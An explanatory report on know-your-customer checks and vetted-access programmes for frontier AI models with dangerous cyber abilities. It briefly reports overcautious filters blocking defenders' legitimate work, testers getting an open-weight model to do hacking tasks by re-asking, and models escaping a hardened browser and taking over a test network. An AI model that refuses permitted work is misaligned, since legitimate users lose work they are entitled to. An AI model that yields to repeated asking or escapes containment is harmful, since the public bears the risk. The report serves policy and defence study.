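# Know-Your-Customer Requirements and Use Restrictions for Dual-Use Frontier AI Models

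## Models with some dangerous uses, and the restrictions proposed for them

Know-your-customer requirements and use restrictions for AI are rules about who may use a powerful model, and for what. They concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, and in particular those with dual-use capabilities. These are abilities that serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends, and the clearest current example is skill at finding flaws in software. Without such rules, a developer can only offer the model to everyone or withhold it. With them, the developer can offer it to certain users or for certain uses. The phrase "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking, where it means establishing who a customer is, and how risky, before and during service.

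*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. A programmer might make this request so she can patch the flaws before anyone else finds them. Someone who copied the code from a company he plans to rob could also call it "my code", attach the same files and get the same list of flaws, so the request alone doesn't show whether the user is honest.

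Reading a request more closely does little to show whether the answer will be used for harm, because that information is usually not in the request. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that whether a model's output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that developers can't see while building the model. For example, copywriting is useful to a company drafting internal memos but harmful when propagandists use it. A developer who judges by the text alone will sometimes let an attacker through (a false acceptance) and sometimes turn a defender away (a false rejection), and a stricter filter mostly reduces the first error by increasing the second. OpenAI's filters can obstruct defenders in this way. When a user asked the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 to write a working demonstration of a published flaw, a normal step in checking that a repair holds,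 the system flagged or declined the request. In the flagged case, OpenAI pointed the user to its programme for vetted security workers.

### Four bands of risk

*Frontier AI Regulation* lists the restrictions that might supply the missing context. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a short summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called it healthy to suspect such a paper of leaning towards the companies' interests.

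Under the proposal, developers would assess how dangerous a model is and use the result to decide whether and how to release it. The sample scheme has four bands, each illustrated by an imaginary system. It refers to a model's weights, which are the numbers the model acquired in training, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

| Result of the assessment | What the developer should do | Imaginary example |
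|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Release without extra restrictions from frontier-AI rules | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch closely, for perhaps 12 months | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights |
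| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Release behind state-of-the-art safeguards | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict the genetic make-up of pathogens that escape the immunity vaccines give |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | Do not release; guard against theft; consider deleting the model | An assistant that can design a new pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself |

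The vaccine assistant is a difficult case because withholding it would mean losing the vaccines it could help develop, while releasing it freely would give people a way to defeat vaccines. For models like this, Anderljung and colleagues suggested KYC requirements, restrictions on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications, deployment only for beneficial applications, and stringent monitoring after release. They added that developers should have the reliability of such safeguards "rigorously assessed".

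By the paper's wording, a model is unfit for release if nobody can reduce its severe risks with "sufficiently high" confidence, a level the scheme doesn't quantify. Two models with identical abilities could therefore fall into different bands if one has safeguards that have held up under testing and the other has safeguards that fail or that nobody has tried to break. The imaginary examples obscure this somewhat because they describe each system by its raw ability. If the vaccine assistant's safeguards fail, it belongs with the models that should stay unreleased.

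Whether a capability counts as dangerous also depends on what the model is compared with. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could manage without it, a difference usually called uplift. If instructions for some weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little. Company policies use the same idea with their own baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, as quoted in METR's comparison of developers' published safety rules, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is based on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. The fixed year prevents a developer from pointing to a rival's equally capable model and reporting almost no uplift from its own, as it could if the baseline moved with the technology.

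A model's placement can also change. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a light version of the assessment regularly, for instance every three months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after release.

### What each restriction depends on

A hosted model usually has some general defences before any of these restrictions apply. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as a request to steal passwords. A classifier is a separate program that labels requests or outputs as harmful or harmless and can block them. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The most valuable is a universal jailbreak, which works across nearly all harmful requests in a domain. Even without a jailbreak, refusal training and classifiers that work from the text of a conversation can't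 deal well with a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code", because the text may not show whose code it is. The restrictions on Anderljung and colleagues' list use facts from outside the text. The paper gives each restriction only a phrase, so the explanations below use the vaccine assistant as an example.

Under KYC, what a model will answer depends on who is asking. If the developer establishes that an account belongs to a vaccine laboratory, for example, it lets the assistant answer questions about immune escape that the assistant would decline from a stranger. The developer can also use this information to tighten restrictions. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's newest models refuse a broader range of security questions from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk than from everyone else.

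Limits on fine-tuning depend on what the customer wants to do to the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, which companies sell as a service to help customers get better results on their own tasks. Anderljung and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned on labelled examples of propaganda to detect it; the same examples would presumably be of some use to a person who wanted to write propaganda. They justify limits as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from growing further. Another reason for limits is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A laboratory entitled to use the vaccine assistant might still not be allowed to train it on a private collection of immune-escape data, so an identity check alone is not enough to decide whether to permit fine-tuning.

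A prohibited application is defined by its purpose. For example, the developer's usage policy, the contractual rules on what its models may do for customers, may forbid anyone from using the assistant to make a pathogen evade immunity. Everything the policy does not forbid stays open to everyone. The weakness is that, as in the opening example, the developer cannot see a customer's purpose directly, so it has to rely on what customers declare or infer their purpose from what they ask.

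Restricting deployment to beneficial applications reverses that default. The phrase can be read in several ways, but it adds something to a list of bans only if the developer names the settings in which the model may be used, such as a public vaccine programme, and prohibits all others. Unlike a list of bans, this blocks uses that nobody foresaw, including beneficial ones. Anderljung and colleagues also argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and stay undetected, which makes the difference important. When a developer understands a model's abilities poorly, allowing only named settings is safer but rules out more beneficial uses.

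In practice, developers combine these conditions. In trusted-access programmes, they vet users and limit the permitted work, in exchange for capabilities or looser safeguards that ordinary accounts do not get. Monitoring then shows whether customers still use the model as they said they would. METR found in December 2025 that all twelve companies with published frontier safety policies had committed to some measures of this general kind at deployment, though the policies differ greatly in detail.

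### Hosted and open-weight models

These restrictions assume that someone controls access to the model. This is true of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Each request comes from an account, which can be linked to a verified identity. A classifier can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Customers who want to fine-tune the model must submit their data for approval. If the developer discovers a new jailbreak, it can repair the safeguards for every user at once. It can also close accounts or withdraw the model if necessary.

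An open-weight model is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and modify. After the download, users need no account, their requests don't pass through the developer, and they can fine-tune the model on anything. A licence may still forbid certain applications, but the developer cannot see whether users comply. Checking identities before the download restricts access only until someone shares the weights. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights, but within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms.

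*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, describes the loss as permanent. Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. Refusal training remains in the weights after release, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's testers did not need to reverse it in the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times. Safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in government tests, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since released the weights.

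Releasing a model's weights can still be a good choice in general. AISI lists several benefits: users can run open-weight models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change or disappear, and some safety research needs access to the weights. But openly releasing the vaccine assistant would remove nearly every restriction on the list.

Hosting has limits, since thieves can steal weights and competitors can reproduce abilities. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag may be longer for the most capable models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the American government's testing centre, placed Kimi K3 significantly below the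 most recent frontier models. On these figures, restrictions on a hosted model only delay the spread of similar abilities without safeguards, but the delay is useful because it gives defenders some months to fix weaknesses.

### Models that now fit the description

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous, but that is no longer true of hacking. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have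 been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Expert testers also saw it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the host computer.

Outside testers have found much the same, with some limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the model scored 39% on its "Hard" challenges, which use real software and hardware, up from 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed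 run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model's first complete attack on a small, weakly defended network had been reported only in April. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz also notes that no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack, that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A person with no hacking skill would presumably gain a lot from a tool that does the whole job alone, at least against a network like this one.

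AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what a member of the public could get it to do. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. That is a company's judgement of its own product, and it is the reason Astra falls among the models with some safe uses under the 2023 scheme, rather than among those that should not be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release on 3 September. OpenAI planned to allow advanced security work first for a small group of testers, then for defenders it had vetted.

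## Know-Your-Customer checks and what they can establish

An AI company has to learn something about its applicants to let defenders in and keep attackers out. AI companies have borrowed the name KYC and most of their method from banks.

The international rules for banks come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that sets standards against money laundering. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) summarises FATF's Recommendation 10 as requiring a bank to verify its clients' identities, identify the beneficial owners and understand the purpose of the business relationship. A company's beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the paperwork names someone else.

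A bank starts by asking for a name, an address and similar details (identification), then compares the answers with documents or records that the customer didn't write (verification). If the customer is a company, the bank has to do the same for the beneficial owners. The bank then rates the customer's risk and uses the rating to decide how much further to investigate. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, give the example of someone who tries to open an account with a suitcase of cash. This is legal, but money launderers do it too, so the bank should ask where the money came from and report the visit to the authorities. The bank also keeps reviewing the account after it opens and may change the rating, for example if a bakery starts receiving large transfers from abroad.

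Each of these steps has a counterpart for users of AI models. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists them: the AI company asks for an ID or a photo, asks what the customer wants the model for, builds a risk profile, watches requests and answers for suspicious patterns, and reports what it finds to the police.

Know-Your-Customer checks suit AI models less well than they suit banking, though. A bank can compare a payment's amount, sender and recipient with what it knows of the customer, but a request to a model is text, often with no second party whose records could confirm it. The number of requests is also a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that identity checks on companies renting computers to train models involve a few large customers with long jobs, while requests to a finished model are small, numerous and often generated by programs. One person can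 also spread a project across many accounts so that none of them looks unusual.

### Identity, profession and intent

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) overstates what KYC can do when it describes it as a way to verify the "identity and intent" of clients. A check may try to establish five different things, and the evidence for them gets weaker down the list.

| What the company wants to know | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
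|---|---|---|
| The person exists | Government photo ID | The document is forged or stolen |
| This person holds the account | Live selfie when applying, physical key when logging in | The holder lets someone else use it |
| The organisation is real | Registration number, tax records | It is a registered company with no real business |
| The profession fits the request | Certificates, published work, test reports | A qualified person has criminal plans |
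| The intent is benign | None directly | The applicant lies, or has a change of heart later |

To check an applicant's identity, organisation and profession, a developer can look for records made by someone else, such as a passport office, a company registry or an examining body. No such record exists for intent, and an applicant who is honest when she applies may form a bad intention later. The developer can only infer intent from the other facts and from the customer's subsequent behaviour. These inferences can still be good. For example, a security tester with ten years of published work is less likely to be planning an attack than the holder of an anonymous account opened yesterday.

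Developers can also ask for evidence that the work is authorised instead of asking what the user intends. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) ties wider access to stronger confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. If a tester says that a hospital has hired her to attack its network, the developer can ask for the contract or call the hospital. This makes it harder for her to lie about having the hospital's permission, but she could still keep a copy of the flaws she finds and sell it.

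A cheaper substitute is to compare the customer's line of business with the stated use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for customers of computing providers, using a signed declaration and official business records. The comparison would catch, for example, a bakery that wants to develop attack software. In the proposal, it is one of several layers of enforcement, because criminals can create shell companies, which have no substantive business of their own.

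### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its requirements in some detail. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three access tiers, each with its own entry conditions. Defense Access covers defensive work, Red Team Access covers authorised offensive testing, and Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids.

Suppose a six-person security-testing firm wants Red Team Access. An administrator of the firm's account signs in to an online portal and applies for the whole firm. She holds her passport, driving licence or national identity card up to the camera. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* excludes photocopies, screenshots and IDs stored on a phone. She may also have to take a live selfie, which makes a stolen passport harder to use because the thief's face would have to match the photo. She then enters the firm's legal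 name, address and registration number, and describes what the team does and how it will use Claude.

For Defense Access that would be nearly everything, apart from a promise about login security and acceptance of the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For offensive work the firm must also show that testing is its trade. Any one of these is enough:

- a recent credit, in the firm's name, for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities;
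- the right to issue numbers in that catalogue;
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams;
- a testing accreditation such as CREST.

A small firm with none of them must instead show all four of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a client reference or a redacted contract or test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic wants evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

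The requirements differ for an in-house red team, a group of employees who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Their employer has to prove that it runs a security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and name the team's leader. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team has to provide a certificate, some public work or a redacted internal report.

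Every organisation at this tier must also attest that it runs background checks on staff, controls their devices and uses secure logins. Anthropic's instructions don't include a request for the results of the background checks, so it relies on the employer for the part of the vetting that comes closest to assessing a person's character. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, although high demand has slowed reviews. In the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

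Most of this evidence shows competence, which a malicious tester would also need. The CVE credit is somewhat better evidence of good intent, since a firm normally earns one by finding a flaw and reporting it so that it can be fixed. But the credit shows only that the firm reported one flaw, and it might sell the next one.

Banks ask corporate customers about their beneficial owners, an important question that neither Anthropic's instructions for applicants nor those in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* mention. OpenAI says it may carry out "compliance or risk screening", which could cover ownership. Without a check on ownership, a registration number establishes that a company exists but not who owns or controls it.

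### OpenAI's automated checks and physical keys

OpenAI relies more on automation. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued for using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, rather than deciding arbitrarily or by hand who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to automate the process over time.

Individuals applying to the programme, now called Daybreak, must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Persona, an identity-checking company that Anthropic also uses, handles the verification. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI combines a government ID check with further KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Businesses may have to supply registration or tax numbers and show that the applicant has authority to act for them. OpenAI's support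 staff cannot override a rejection or explain which check failed.

OpenAI is stricter about logins, and since 1 October 2026 it has required individual members to register a physical security key to keep their access. The rule is meant to defeat phishing, in which a fake login page collects the victim's password. The key answers a challenge from the genuine site using a secret that never leaves the device, so the user has nothing to type into a fake one. OpenAI also requires proof of the key's model, because a credential stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members must switch on an account setting, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), that also disables passwords and account recovery by email or text message. When OpenAI announced the rule, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing.

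The passport check connects a person to an account once, and the security key protects the account at every later login. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that these keys make compromised accounts harder and more expensive to create and resell. The alliance is an industry body that promotes the keys, so it has an interest in this claim, but the argument is sound for stolen accounts. It is weaker when the owner sells access, because she can mail the key to the buyer or stay logged in and type the buyer's requests herself.

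### How many get through

Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and a Know-Your-Customer check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest.

The check admits ten of the 100 malicious applicants and turns away 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. This reduces the share of malicious users from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,500 of those admitted. But 98% of the people refused are honest, so a refusal on its own is very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious.

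Allowing retries reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. If each malicious applicant can try five times, with the same 90% chance of failure each time and independent errors, the chance of failing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41 of the 100 get in. If honest applicants could also try five times, and their errors were just as independent, almost none would stay locked out.

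In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. A researcher who lacks a certificate will probably still lack it a few days later, while a fraudster may learn from each refusal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and recommends that they bring stronger evidence, which helps honest people who uploaded the wrong document but also helps fraudsters improve their applications. OpenAI allows some retries but doesn't give reasons for rejection, and it lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. This gives fraudsters less to learn from, but honest applicants have to guess what went wrong.

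A 90% success rate at stopping malicious applicants also doesn't show which ones get through. If 80 of 100 malicious applicants are careless and 20 are skilled, a check that stops all of the careless ones and half of the skilled ones has a 90% success rate, but all ten applicants it admits are skilled.

### Evidence from banks

Banking offers some evidence on how such checks perform in practice, because political scientists have posed as suspicious customers. In an early experiment, described in EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, researchers posing as 21 invented customers sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that set up companies for clients. Every email asked for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. Nearly half of the firms did not collect the ID that the law requires, according to BYU News' *No ID needed to form shell company, study finds*.

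To test banks, Findley and colleagues then founded twelve companies. Some looked like vehicles for corruption or for financing terrorism, and others looked harmless. The researchers randomly assigned the companies' emailed requests for an account to 12,000 banks and other financial firms around the world. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that the banks barely distinguished between the companies, either in how often they offered their services or in how well they identified the owners. Raising a company's stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million also made no significant difference.

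*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the investigative journalism network ICIJ, reports that about a third of the institutions' replies asking for documents didn't specify that these had to confirm the beneficial owner, so papers from any representative would have been enough. Banks tended to accept or reject the riskiest customers outright, although the rules call for closer checks.

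The experiment measured how firms answered emails, so some might still have caught the problem before transferring any money. It also couldn't count criminals who never applied because they expected a check. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a written KYC rule stops 90% of the people it is meant to stop.

Findley and colleagues blame routines in which bank staff follow standard scripts, leaving little room for the individual judgement that a risk rating requires. OpenAI prefers automated, objective criteria, which software applies to everyone. The British bankers Findley and colleagues describe, by contrast, excused missing checks on high-risk customers because the customers were "very nice". But a fixed list of criteria is also a script, and a patient criminal can work through it. A well-funded group could probably register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers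 who believe the business is genuine. That would take time and money and leave traces for investigators, so the list should deter casual attackers far better than determined ones.

OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

### Hard cases

An independent researcher without credentials is the easiest applicant to identify but one of the hardest to assign to an access tier. Anthropic admits individuals to Defense Access based on an ID and a description of their work, and it lists bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in exchange for rewards, among the intended users. Red Team Access is only for organisations. A lone researcher could register a business and wait a year, but she would still need a second certified tester. OpenAI also limits individual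 applications to its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, though it says some individuals have higher access as an exception.

Restricting access to organisations fits badly with OpenAI's aim of serving legitimate defenders "large and small". The best defence of the rule is that an organisation has safeguards an individual can't easily match, such as colleagues who might notice misconduct and a business that would suffer from a scandal. But that is a better reason to ask individuals for more evidence than to give them no way of offering it.

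An employee who turns malicious after approval will have passed every check honestly, because her documents are genuine and the background check covers only her past. Anthropic limits the damage by capping Red Team Access at 75 users and restricting it to the team named in the application, though the customer can add members of that team without a new review. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, suggests regular revalidation, or access that lasts only until a specific job is finished, such as finding and patching the flaws in one software component. For the riskiest models, it would confine use to secured terminals in controlled buildings. A time limit shortens the period in which a newly malicious employee can do harm, and a narrow job makes odd requests easier to spot. Because of KYC, the AI company also knows whom to report if it later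 detects the abuse.

Identity checks are easier to pass with a borrowed identity when its real owner cooperates. A criminal who has bought a scan of a stranger's passport must still produce the physical document and a matching selfie. If he pays the stranger to help, she can show her own passport and face, register the key, and hand it over. OpenAI allows one verification per person, so a group wanting 50 accounts must recruit 50 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. OpenAI's contract with organisations also forbids customers to share or sell access, makes them responsible for everything done with their credentials, and lifts the usual limits on their liability. These terms matter to a real security firm with assets to lose but have little effect on a shell company with an empty bank account.

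A verified reseller may build a product on the model and sell it to people the developer has never heard of. Cloud platforms can cause a similar problem. OpenAI wrote in April that it may have less direct visibility into the user and the purpose of a request when access runs through a third party. A bank would try to trace the beneficial owner behind an account, but tracing the people behind a software product is much harder because it may have thousands of users who come and go.

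OpenAI bars Daybreak members from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders, and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic allows some services for outside customers, but each needs separate approval. A firm may use Claude to do security work for clients if its own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. It may also sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write their own requests are not yet eligible.

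This is a neat solution, because Anthropic doesn't need to know the end customers if they can't steer the model, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. A client could hire an honest testing firm to attack a competitor's network, and the firm, rather than Anthropic, would then have to discover that the client had no right to order the test.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks burden honest applicants, who make up nearly all applicants. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried about what would happen to their passports and photographs. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, and that Anthropic uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal obligations, not to train models. Anthropic's staff can view the records when necessary, for instance to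 review an appeal.

These promises leave some risk, because Persona holds many people's documents in one place and the law can compel it to disclose them. DL News reports that researchers allege that data from OpenAI's checks goes directly to government agencies. The allegation remains unproven. The researchers found code that would let operators file reports, but this doesn't prove anyone has filed one about OpenAI's users.

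A verified name also makes stored conversations more revealing. BlueDot Impact raises the case of people who use a chatbot as a therapist, and answers that such conversations hardly need dangerous capabilities. It is therefore sensible to require identification only for capabilities that warrant it. Anthropic mostly does this for security work, since ordinary code review and patching require no application. Members of its programme must accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption that permits zero data retention, under which the provider stores no record of requests and outputs. Security professionals may dislike retention more than the selfie, because their requests can describe unfixed flaws in a client's network.

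Some people can't pass at all, whatever they intend. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories. Others fail for technical reasons. The forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes a member since April whose work address didn't meet the new login rules. On the advice of OpenAI's support staff, the member opened a personal account and passed Persona's check, but was still refused without a specific reason. The rule of one verification per person might explain the refusal, though the post doesn't confirm this. OpenAI has also admitted to a verification error of its own. It then removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

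Banks have excluded customers in larger numbers. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, describes how HSBC closed the accounts of several non-profit organisations. One was a think tank that the British government funded for counter-terrorism work, and HSBC said only that the think tank "fell outside the bank's risk appetite". Large banks have also withdrawn services from banks in poor countries, which cuts off credit to small firms there. A bank that fears a fine loses little by dropping a customer who brings in little money, and an AI company could reason the same way about a researcher on a cheap plan.

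Not every refusal reflects prejudice. After the politician Nigel Farage lost his accounts at the private bank Coutts, Britain's financial regulator investigated and found no cases from 2021/22 of banks dropping customers over their political views. *Debanked* (2024), published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, criticises the inquiry but broadly accepts its finding.

AI companies can partly answer the charge of exclusion by pointing out that refused applicants keep access to the ordinary model. That leaves them with a better fallback than people whose bank accounts are closed, and it may be enough for everyday programming. But it doesn't help a defender whose work is blocked by the ordinary model's safeguards, and she may turn to an open-weight model, which no developer monitors. Similarly, according to the Center for Global Development, financial regulators find transactions harder to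 track once money-transfer firms can no longer send funds electronically.

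## Access limited to vetted users for defensive and scientific work

In a restricted beneficial-use deployment, a developer gives only vetted users access to a dangerous capability and specifies what work they may do with it.

Restricted deployment is easy to confuse with two more familiar arrangements. In a staged release, a small group gets the model first and everyone else gets it later. Under a general ban on misuse, everyone gets it now and agrees to some rules. For example, suppose a stranger wants the model to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Under a general ban, he could ask for one today if he agreed to the rules. Under a staged release, he would have to wait for the wider release. Under a restricted deployment, he would have no access unless he became a vetted tester or the developer changed its mind about the danger.

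A staged release makes sense if the danger shrinks with time, for example because defenders use their head start to fix the flaws the model can find. A head start isn't enough if the danger will be about the same a year later.

A developer can release a model in stages while keeping its offensive skills restricted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organisations. In June it announced Claude Fable 5, a version of the same class of model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work. Competition can turn a restriction into a delay, whatever the developer intends. If open-weight models reach similar skill within months, as AISI's measurements suggest for hacking, unvetted users can wait for one of those.

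*Asymmetry by Design* calls this way of favouring defenders "differential access". It describes three approaches for increasingly risky capabilities: promote access, manage access, and deny by default. Even deny by default gives some defenders access, because they have to prepare for attackers who will have similar capabilities. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, defenders can't use it to prepare.

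### A separate model, looser safeguards or finished results

A developer can loosen the safeguards around its ordinary model for vetted users, or train a more permissive model for them. Which works better depends on whether the refusals come from a classifier or from the model's training. The developer can switch off a classifier for one account, but refusal training changes the model's weights, and undoing it generally takes more training.

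*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% without the outer filters, which OpenAI removes for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore came from the model itself, not the filters. OpenAI reserves requests of this kind for its upper access tier, so removing the filters may still help with milder work, such as investigating a break-in.

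A separate model is also easy to withhold, since the developer can grant access to it account by account. But specialised models have drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on a hard exploit-writing test under the standard step limit. Specialised models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027, less than a year after introducing it.

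Anthropic mostly adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by customer tier instead, so vetted users get each new model without waiting for a separate version. The looser setting could reach unvetted people who share an account with vetted users, so both companies leave it off on most business products until an administrator assigns it to particular people or projects.

In August, Anthropic added an option that gives customers a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific output, such as a patch. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes,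 but they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. For help with repairs, they use the models they already have, and a person must approve every patch.

Output-only access works well for many defenders, who want the flaws fixed and have no use for an exploit. An attacker could still misuse the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", though. Anthropic describes the service as scanning code the customer owns, but a thief with a business account and a stolen copy of the code would presumably get the same list of flaws. That list would give him some of the first steps of an attack, though he would still have to turn a flaw into an attack by himself or with another model.

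Developers also have to choose between inviting users and publishing criteria. Invitation is quick and lets the developer start with the maintainers of the most widely used software. Published criteria show outsiders what they must meet and give them grounds to dispute a rejection. Axios reports that the leading companies are converging on selective access, and that this gives them a say in which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Published criteria reduce that power only partly. OpenAI still weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which no registry can confirm, and it says that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access.

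### Anthropic's route from Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing, the April programme, initially admitted participants by selection. It had about 50, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

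In June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the newcomers included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, and the Financial Times named NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among them. Admitting these organisations first made sense if the aim was to protect the software and services on which most people depend, but it left nearly all other professional network defenders without access.

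Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program previously had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers and added the more capable Mythos models to all of them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
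| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers do mainly offensive work | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None set; longer than for Red Team Access |
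| Role of the US government in the review | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on every application |

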